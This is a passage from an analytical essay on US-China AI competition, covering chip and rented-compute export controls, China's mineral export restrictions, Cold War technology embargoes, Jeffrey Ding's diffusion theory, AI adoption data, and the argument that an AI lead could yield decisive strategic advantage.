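Washington controls only part of this chain directly. It claims authority over chips made abroad because their makers use American technology, and since 2022 it has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from getting chipmaking machines, as the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts. Electricity is the only input in the table that gives neither country leverage over the other. If anything, a power shortage is more likely to slow American data centres than Chinese ones.

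### From chips to rented compute

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the limit on connection speed. A year later BIS replaced that limit with one based on processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). At the same time it tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

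The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip than any the United States had approved for China before. In January BIS introduced case-by-case licensing in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The text in the Federal Register (2026) limits China to at most half as many of each such chip as American customers get. But the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, whereas Japan's government did not turn away oil in 1941.

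Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The 2023 rules barred sales to Chinese-owned firms in other countries, and BIS repeated the ban in May 2026 guidance (Tolomia, 2026). The rules were unclear on whether a Malaysian company could buy the chips and sell time on them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

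BIS closed this gap in a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. It came after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- A data centre anywhere in the world needs an American license to use covered chips to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries.
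- Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license, which means until mid-February 2027.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting requirements.
- BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of country tiers that it had never enforced.

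The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 750 chips would take about five months to complete the same run. The limit therefore allows research and the training of small models, but is too low for competing at the frontier.

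BIS may not have the legal power to do this. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its support for the bill, and a data-centre operator could argue this in court.

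### China's minerals

China began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the American rule on memory, it banned sales of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, disk drives and missiles. In October 2025 it claimed control over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). The United States makes a similar claim over chips made in Taiwan.

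Rare earths met the four conditions well, at least in the short run. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.* (2025) reported that China's share of gallium was 99% and that nobody expected new Western sources to produce much within twelve months. Manufacturers held small stocks, and Ford had to stop a Chicago plant for about a week in May 2025 because it ran out of magnets.

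Trump answered China's October controls by threatening an additional 100% tariff. Within three weeks he and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China had used its export controls to get relief from an American one, which is more than the Arab oil producers achieved against Israel in 1973.

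China has since extended the pause on the October measures to 10 January 2027. On 24 November, eight days after the American rule on rented compute, it also extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, to 27 January. China still requires export licences and bans sales to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because the extensions are short, China can still threaten to reimpose the restrictions during trade talks.

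The threat to cut off supply probably gets weaker with use. After China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine and cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. The economist Laura Alfaro and her colleagues found in 2025 that China's export restrictions in that period led to more innovation outside China in the industries that used rare earths most.

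### Why an embargo on chips works slowly

Unlike oil, which a navy can burn only once, chips can run in a data centre for years. A country cut off from new chips can therefore keep doing everything it already does with the ones it has.

Suppose two countries each have 100 units of compute. One doubles its stock every year, and an embargo keeps the other at 100. After three years the first has 800 units, eight times as many as the second. If a tenth of the embargoed country's chips also failed each year, it would have about 73 units left, and the ratio would be about eleven to one.

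The gap is much smaller if the embargoed country can make its own chips. Suppose it makes 25 units in the first year and doubles production every year. Over three years it adds 25, 50 and 100 units, which brings its total to 275 and the ratio down to 2.9 to one (ignoring breakdowns). Renting another 75 units abroad gives it 350 to use and lowers the ratio to 2.3 to one. But the owner can switch off rented compute overnight. That makes renting the part of China's supply most like oil, and it is why the November rule could hurt within months while the original chip ban took years.

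The leader can also grow faster than in this example. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A stock growing at that rate would be almost sixteen times as large after three years. At that rate, the latest year's chips also hold more computing power than all earlier ones combined, so a stockpile loses its value quickly even if every chip still works.

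A country short of compute also has more ways to compensate than Japan had when it was short of oil. Japan had no technique that would have let its battleships sail on a tenth of the fuel, but better training methods get more out of the same chips, and distillation lets a follower skip some of the leader's work.

### What the controls have done so far

China has little of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, and neither figure counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

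Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Trade records support the idea that smuggling was extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

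The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's current supply of AI compute to renting and another fifth to smuggling, according to the Hindustan Times. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research puts the rented share at roughly 30%, in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. On either estimate, China has been getting between two-fifths and half of its compute by routes that Washington now wants to close. The embargo has worked poorly so far, but because China relies so much on these routes, better enforcement could still do a lot of damage.

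Huawei can't replace these chips soon. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their total processing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100s that Nvidia's output would equal. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, much of it from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese company CXMT now makes a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that memory is usable.

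The worked example can be roughly applied to these figures. If smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s in total. Huawei's 2026 production adds about 44% to that. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the time, and Nvidia's 2026 output alone more than doubles that. So China's compute is still growing substantially, but Huawei's production alone isn't enough to keep China's share of the world's compute from falling.

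Chinese developers have complained of shortages for some time. At a conference in January, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with America might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving existing customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research (Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*). Tang sounded far more confident by June. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long.

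The November rule has brought more specific warnings. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would take longer to train a future version of the company's Hunyuan model, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that would have served ByteDance. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases, according to Ahmed, while data centres elsewhere in Asia now have capacity they can't fill. That unused capacity is stronger evidence than the executives' warnings, because executives who miss their targets have an obvious reason to blame Washington.

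Companies that build products on existing models have hardly noticed the chip controls, according to an education-technology founder quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. These companies rarely train their own models, so the controls target the development of frontier models much more than the use of AI across China's economy.

It is hard to say how much of China's shortage the controls caused. UBS, a bank, estimated that China's leading internet companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American peers. Firms spend less when they can't buy the chips they want, but Chinese AI companies also earn far less than American ones and would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Most broad measures put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, which is surprisingly close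 for a country with about a tenth of the compute. Either compute matters less than its advocates think, or distillation and rented chips have made up for the shortage. If the second explanation is right, the lag should grow in 2027, when distillation and rented chips will both be harder to get.

### Slowing a rival or training one

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations defends the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, so selling China better American chips would give away an advantage that China can't get for itself. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will stay three to four years behind on chip performance until at least 2030, which supports the first part of his argument.

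Critics respond that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to prevent. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made limited progress towards their original aims, while Beijing's drive for self-reliance has clearly accelerated. Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and pushed Nvidia's share of the Chinese market below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who benefits from selling chips to China, has long argued that America benefits when China depends on American chips.

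People usually cite Huawei's research budget as evidence that restrictions make Chinese firms invest more. Huawei spent about 102 billion yuan (14% of revenue) on research in 2018, the year before Washington blacklisted it, and about 180 billion (21%) in 2024. But its research spending was growing quickly before 2019 too, and the share rose partly because its phone sales collapsed. More spending also doesn't guarantee results, because a good memory chip factory depends on years of practice that money can't quickly replace.

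Sellers lose as well. Matteo Crosignani of the New York Fed and his colleagues found in 2024 that American suppliers hit by export controls lost a total of about $130 billion in market value, and that their employment and profits fell. They could have spent those lost profits on staying ahead.

I think the disagreement is mostly about time. If the next three or four years of AI development matter far more than the following ten, slowing China down is very valuable, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 is an acceptable consequence. If the rivalry lasts for decades, OPEC's experience is a warning, since its customers also needed about ten years to escape its control. Nobody yet knows which is true, and the controls are much easier to defend if the next few years matter most.

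### The Cold War embargo

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris called CoCom. The limits covered weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including computers. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and every member had a veto. Members regularly removed older products from the control list once the Soviet Union could make them itself, much as the United States now lets China buy chips a generation or two behind the best.

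The Soviet Union stayed far behind in computing. Around 1968 its planners gave up on several Soviet designs and decided to copy the IBM System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, and by then IBM had a newer line. In the 1980s American estimates put the Soviet lag in computers at roughly ten years. The embargo explains part of this lag, but Soviet factories also had poor quality control and no competition, and neither is true of Chinese AI companies.

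Companies also evaded CoCom's export controls. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold a shipyard in Leningrad computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. To get the export licenses, they described the machines as simpler models.

The United States often found its allies harder to manage than its enemy. For most of the 1950s CoCom restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but the British, French, West German and Italian governments told their firms to honour the contracts, and he gave up within five months. With the November 2026 rule, Washington is similarly asking data centres in Malaysia and Singapore to turn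 away good customers for its benefit. Those governments are less closely tied to the United States than Reagan's allies were, but American chips are far harder to replace than American pipeline parts were.

Western companies lost little under CoCom because the Soviet bloc bought little from the West. Even so, a panel of the US National Academies estimated that American export controls cost the economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The chip controls lack CoCom's advantage because China is a much larger customer and supplies many of the things its opponents need.

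### Can one country gather up all the AI?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in chapter 11 of *Nexus* (2024) that AI can concentrate power in a way that oil could not. Earlier empires relied on land, cotton and oil, and nobody could move all of those to one country. Data and algorithms weigh almost nothing, so "the world's algorithmic power can be concentrated in a single hub", and engineers in one country might control the code that everybody else depends on.

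The compute figures support him more than one might expect. The United States has about 72% of the AI compute of recent years but produces only about a fifth of the world's oil. At the end of 2025, just five American firms owned more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone had about a quarter.

But oil was once nearly as concentrated. In 1940 the United States pumped more than 60% of the world's oil, which is why it could harm Japan so badly. Its share fell as other countries found and drilled their own fields. Other countries can also build data centres, and they don't need to discover a natural deposit first.

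Harari's hub would also be less self-sufficient than a country with its own oil wells. The data centres may be in Texas, but they depend on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and China. The United States can gather the finished chips in one place only as long as these countries keep selling the goods and services needed to make them.

The ease of moving algorithms is also a weaker argument for concentration than Harari suggests, because a model can leave a country as easily as a company can bring it in, whether someone steals the file or the developer publishes it for download. Harari himself doubts that there will be a single hub. He thinks American chip controls will slow China for a while and then push it to build a separate digital world, divided from the American one by what he calls a Silicon Curtain.

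## Inventing a general technology and adopting it widely

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but a country with many chips can still gain little from them if its hospitals, banks and factories hardly use AI. Scholars who study how technology shifts power between countries disagree about whether it matters more to lead a new industry or to use its products widely.

### Two theories of how technology shifts power

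The leading-sector theory, which political scientists such as George Modelski and William Thompson developed, starts from a single new industry such as cotton textiles. The firms that pioneer it have few competitors at first, so they can charge high prices and export heavily. Their monopoly profits pay for more research and, through taxes, for armed forces. The advantage comes early and shrinks as other countries learn to make the same goods. A government that believes this theory should fund elite research and keep know-how from leaking abroad.

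Jeffrey Ding doubts that cotton explains Britain's rise. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals, even if somebody else invented it. Such a technology, electricity for example, improves for decades and has uses in most industries. The gains come slowly because they depend on many further inventions and changes in working habits. Ding thinks success depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

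A country could gain more from a small productivity improvement across most of its economy than from a large one in a single industry. In a hypothetical case, if an industry that makes up 3% of the economy doubles its productivity, the country can produce about 3% more with the same workers and machines. A technology that raises productivity by only 10%, but across 80% of the economy, adds 8%. High profits from the single industry's exports could narrow the difference.

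Ding's claim is narrower than his book's title suggests. He asked how new technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made the country the most productive economy. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he wasn't offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

### Britain and the slow spread of iron machinery

According to the leading-sector theory, Britain should have pulled ahead soon after the major inventions in cotton and iron, mainly by exporting both. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Ding's book, points out that British productivity and industrial output took off only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that the British economy grew about 1.3% a year from 1780 to 1801 and about 2% a year from 1801 to 1831.

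Ding's best British example is puddling, a way of making cheap wrought iron by stirring molten pig iron. Henry Cort patented it in 1784. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports and brought in little monopoly profit. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding says puddling affected growth only from about 1815, after cheap iron had encouraged precision engineering and many industries had begun to use iron machines.

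France had excellent scientists and, from 1794, an elite engineering school, the École Polytechnique. Britain had more working mechanics, and trade associations that put them in touch with scientists and manufacturers. Apprenticeships probably did more than Britain's mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to artisans but spread only in the 1820s, too late to explain growth that began around 1815.

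The British evidence is mixed. Crafts and Knick Harley, whose estimates persuaded most historians that growth was slow, also concluded that only a few industries, above all cotton, became much more productive, which favours the leading-sector theory. Peter Temin objected in 1997 that Britain went on exporting many other manufactured goods, which it could hardly have done if those industries had not become more productive too. Ding's argument requires growth to have been slow, as Crafts and Harley estimated, but spread across many industries, as Temin argued. Both can be true, but few of the historians involved hold both views.

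### American machine tools and German chemicals

By 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and German chemists led the world. If dominance of a new industry made a country the economic leader, Germany should have taken over from Britain. Stephen Broadberry's estimates of output per worker show how far it was from doing so:

| Output per worker (Britain = 100) | About 1870 | About 1910 |
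|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | 118 |
| Germany | 60 | 76 |

Ding attributes the American rise largely to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Gun makers used them early, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars followed. British, French and German engineers also built sophisticated ones, but American firms used machine tools in more industries.

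Technical education is central to Ding's explanation. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states land to fund colleges that taught "the mechanic arts". Ding says the number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades. He must mean universities that taught engineering, because the country already had more than 200 colleges. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia also trained mechanical engineers and connected them with manufacturers. In Ding's account, Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory and kept them too far from industry. Germany was also slower to agree on standard practices.

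Broadberry's work also raises a serious problem for this explanation. He found that American factory workers were already about twice as productive as British ones in 1870, and that this ratio barely changed before 1914. The United States overtook Britain mainly because people left farming and services such as transport and trade became more productive. Machine tools may explain why American factories were so productive, but they don't explain why the whole economy overtook Britain when it did. Ding could answer that railways and offices were adopting general technologies too, but then machine tools and mechanical engineers would matter less than he says. America also had abundant coal, oil and ore and a huge home market, none of which depended on its system of education.

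### Why Japan didn't overtake the United States

In the late 1980s Japanese firms made about half of the world's semiconductors and dominated consumer electronics. According to the leading-sector theory, Japan should then have overtaken the United States, as many Americans feared it would. Instead Japan stagnated, while output per hour in American business grew by almost 3% a year in the decade after 1995, about twice as fast as in the previous two decades. Ding argues that this happened because American offices, shops and banks made better use of computers, and because the country's universities had set up computer science degrees that produced a broad supply of programmers.

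Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replies. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find the Japanese case especially persuasive because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. When a country both leads an industry and spreads a technology widely, we can't tell from its success which of the two mattered.

But making computers also contributed to the American boom. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity in the late 1990s. Most of that contribution came from using the technology, but a substantial part came from making computers and chips, where American firms such as Intel were very strong.

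David Kang gives other reasons for Japan's failure to catch up. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and its governments put off economic reform, so its economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger by his measure, which combines economic size and efficiency. In the early 1990s its GDP per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP 71%.

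Those two percentages can't both come from the same exchange rate. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85% of American output per head, its economy would have been about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the very strong yen of the time. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely ever to have the larger economy. But population doesn't explain why a country so good at making electronics failed to become as productive as the United States. Ding's theory at least offers an explanation.

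### Can the theory say anything in advance?

Daniel Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but thinks Ding's theory is of little use to governments. Nobody can be sure which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose, and few politicians will spend money on something that pays off in thirty years. He also objects that the theory leaves out politics, since spreading a technology creates losers who may try to stop it. Wei and Solingen give a current example, the Trump administration's attempts to block renewable energy.

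Ding answers that researchers can identify general-purpose technologies fairly early. Sergio Petralia, for instance, searches patents for a technology's vocabulary and counts the fields those patents cover. Ding adds that a theory can help leaders simply by showing them what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would have added to America's supply of AI engineers.

Wei and Solingen raise the more damaging objection that Ding tends to recognise good institutions by their results. Ding concedes that the institutions ranged from evening lectures in the 1820s to computer science degrees in the 1980s, but says they all broadened engineering knowledge. The reasoning could still be circular, because one can always find something in the winning country that broadened knowledge. A fair test has to measure skills first and adoption afterwards. Ding partly does this in a statistical chapter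 on software training and computer use in a larger group of countries.

### A contest lasting decades

If Ding is right, the contest over AI will last for decades. He said in 2022 that AI might not affect national productivity growth until the 2050s, four decades after the advances of the 2010s. He told ChinaTalk that past breakthroughs often took four or five decades to spread, and contrasted this with predictions that AI would change the balance of power within ten years. In January 2026 he was still calling the contest a "diffusion marathon", according to *China vs. USA* (2026).

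On this view, a lead of a few months in models hardly matters. Suppose country A gets a new kind of AI eight months before country B, but A's firms need 30 years to adopt it fully and B's need 20. If both adopt it at a steady pace, B overtakes A two years after A gets the technology, when less than 7% of either economy is using it, and stays ahead.

Ding therefore wants governments to put less effort into guarding breakthroughs and more into helping ordinary firms adopt new technology. One of his proposals is the innovation voucher, a subsidy that a small company can spend on help from a university or an advanced firm. He also prefers technical standards written by industry, as in the United States, because a government that sets them early may lock in technology that becomes outdated.

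In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding expected the United States to do better than China at adopting AI widely, because Chinese firms had made limited use of earlier information technology and China faced regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. China's government has since made the use of AI across industry a national policy.

### Who is using AI

Adoption figures can test this forecast only roughly, because different surveys give wildly different answers.

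| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using AI, late 2025 (Microsoft's estimate) | 28% | 16% |
| People using generative AI, 2025 (separate national surveys) | 55% of adults under 65 | 43% of the population |
| Companies using AI, 2022 (IBM survey) | 25% | 58% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | About 300 | Under 200 |
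| Output per hour worked (United States = 100) | 100 | 20–25 |

Microsoft estimates use partly from activity on its own products, which could undercount people who use Chinese apps. The national surveys rely on people's own answers, and an American who tried a chatbot once counts as much as one who uses it all day. Both methods put the United States 12 percentage points ahead of China, but Americans are 1.75 times as likely to use AI by Microsoft's estimate and about 1.3 times as likely in the surveys. Microsoft's highest figures are for the United Arab Emirates (64%) and Singapore (61%). Neither is likely to become a great power soon, but Ding's theory is about countries that are already large.

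The figures for firms are even less comparable. IBM surveyed managers who knew about their companies' computing, whereas the US Census Bureau surveys employers of every size. The bureau found that 3% of American firms used AI in 2018, about 4% in 2023 and about 10% in autumn 2025. In 2023 and autumn 2025, it asked whether firms had used AI to produce goods or services. At the end of 2025 it asked about AI in any business function instead, and the share rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. The European Union's figure for 2025 was 20%, but it excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. The EU survey asks the same question in every country, and it found that 42% of firms used AI in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. China publishes no equivalent survey of all its firms.

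China installs more than half of the world's new robots, but American factories have more robots per worker when all of China's more than 100 million manufacturing workers are counted. The United States has fewer than 13 million. The International Federation of Robotics once credited China with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, well above the American figure, but that implies a Chinese workforce of only about 37 million. Robot counts are often cited as proof that China is better at adoption, but they also include many industrial robots that repeat fixed movements and use no AI.

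Ding's theory is meant to explain productivity, and here China is far behind. Kang cites Ding's figure that productivity gains produced 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, and takes it as a sign of great potential. But economists writing for the World Bank found that growth in China's total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it. In the United States, output per hour grew by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. AI may be responsible for some of the improvement, but two good years are weak evidence, and American productivity also rose quickly for a while in 2009 and 2010, long before the current AI chatbots.

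So the figures for people and for productivity favour Ding's forecast, while those for firms are inconclusive. All the figures come from a period when most people used AI as a chatbot, and they don't measure who is using it better.

### Mazarr and the competitive society

Michael Mazarr of RAND looks beyond engineers to society as a whole. His argument, as RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) summarises it, is that success in the AI era is a social challenge as well as a technological one. An earlier RAND project on what makes nations competitive had picked out seven characteristics:

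- national ambition and willpower
- a unified national identity
- shared opportunity
- an active state
- effective institutions
- a habit of learning and adapting
- diversity and pluralism

In a June 2026 RAND podcast, Mazarr explained how AI could strengthen or weaken a nation's ambition and the opportunities open to its people. DeepSeek's success prompted a surge of national pride in China, which could feed ambition. But people who let AI think for them, or expect it to take their jobs, may become less ambitious. AI can also expand workers' opportunities by assisting them well, or reduce those opportunities by replacing them. The outcome depends on choices that he thinks Americans have barely begun to discuss.

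Like Ding, he uses Britain and France as an example. He attributes Britain's lead to its entrepreneurs, private capital and networks of engineers. He adds that Britain then needed 50 to 75 years of reform, covering child labour, workers' rights and the vote, to make industrial society bearable, and he doubts there will be as much time to adapt to AI. RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026) lists his recommendations, which include teaching AI skills throughout society, building up expertise in government and using AI to cut bureaucracy.

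Mazarr is right that a country can have the engineers and still fail to adopt a technology because people don't want it. He mentions students in California who refuse to use AI when their universities try to require it. But his list is harder to test than Ding's theory. Almost any successful country shows some ambition and pluralism, and a historian who already knows who won will find them easily. The list also leaves unclear what happens when two of the characteristics conflict, as national unity and pluralism often do.

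In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect AI to divide countries into stronger and weaker ones, though perhaps later than enthusiasts claim. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue that adoption problems, social strain and dependence on other countries will make it hard for a leading power to turn its advantage in AI into dominance.

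### If AI can spread itself

All of Ding's cases involve technologies that people had to install, such as electricity. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached half only around 1919. At first, many owners replaced their steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and managers rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

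Unlike an electric motor, a good enough AI model might be able to redesign the workplace that adopts it. It could study how a company works, write the software to connect its systems, train the staff and then do much of the work itself. That would end the shortage of engineers and managers, which explains most of the delay in Ding's theory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies for roughly this reason, and Ding's reply doesn't address it. This is the most serious objection to applying his theory to AI, because even if his history is right, AI might not take forty years to be widely adopted.

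AI has reached individuals faster than electricity reached factories. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and that personal computers and the internet spread more slowly. There is also evidence that AI can substitute for experience. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average, and by much more for beginners. The best American models can also complete most of the simulated network attack that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as a test, so they can probably do some of the technical work of installing AI in a company.

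But use by individuals doesn't necessarily change a company. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time and had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers used them, against 47% elsewhere, so use depended heavily on management even though anyone can open a chatbot in a browser. The study covers 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work on their own for hours, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported that its AI Index had found uneven effects on jobs and uneven public sentiment even as investment in AI passed $1 trillion.

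Some delays would remain even if AI could do all the engineering. A hospital has to decide who is liable when a model makes a mistake, a factory has to buy new machines, and a manager whose job is at risk may be reluctant to give the model access to the company's files. AI can advise on these problems, but people have to agree to the solutions. The delays will probably be much shorter in software and finance than in construction or nursing.

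Small companies without technical staff offer a way to test the objection. In Ding's theory, they adopt new technologies late because they can't find or afford engineers. If AI is making it possible to adopt AI without engineers, these companies should start to catch up with large firms, and countries with few engineers should start to catch up with those that have many.

Compute would then matter more than it does in Ding's theory, because a country could run as many artificial engineers as its chips allowed, which would favour the United States. A lead in models would also matter more, since firms could put each improvement to use within weeks. But American AI companies sell to most of the world, so a firm in Denmark could install the newest model on the same day as one in Ohio. Anthropic, for one, doesn't sell its models in China, so the lead would give the United States an advantage over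 China but very little over its other competitors.

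## The argument that a lead in AI becomes decisive power

Jeffrey Ding expects a lead of a few months in AI to matter little in a contest that lasts for decades, but some of the people who build AI think such a lead could decide which country dominates all the others. They are describing a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

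Bostrom compared the lag between competitors with the time AI would need to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In earlier races, such as those for the first satellite and the first intercontinental missile, the runner-up usually finished between a few months and a few years after the winner. If the transition to superintelligence takes days, the leader will finish it before a rival six months behind has started. If it takes decades, several countries will go through it at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that the transition doesn't have to be sudden for a lead to be decisive, because a year's lead is worth more when every year brings more progress.

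### Six steps from a lead to dominance

The whole argument runs as follows:

1. One country leads in AI.
2. It uses its AI to speed up its AI research.
3. The gap between it and its rivals widens.
4. It turns the gap into military or economic superiority.
5. Its rivals can't copy it, outbuild it or stop it in time.
6. Its superiority lasts.

Today the first step is true of the United States, which leads China by four to eight months on most broad measures. Each of the other five steps depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts add up. If each has an 80% chance of following, the chance that all five hold is about a third. At 50% each, it is about 3%. But a spectacular success at the second step would make the later ones much easier.

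Proponents rarely defend all six steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Trump's version is "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

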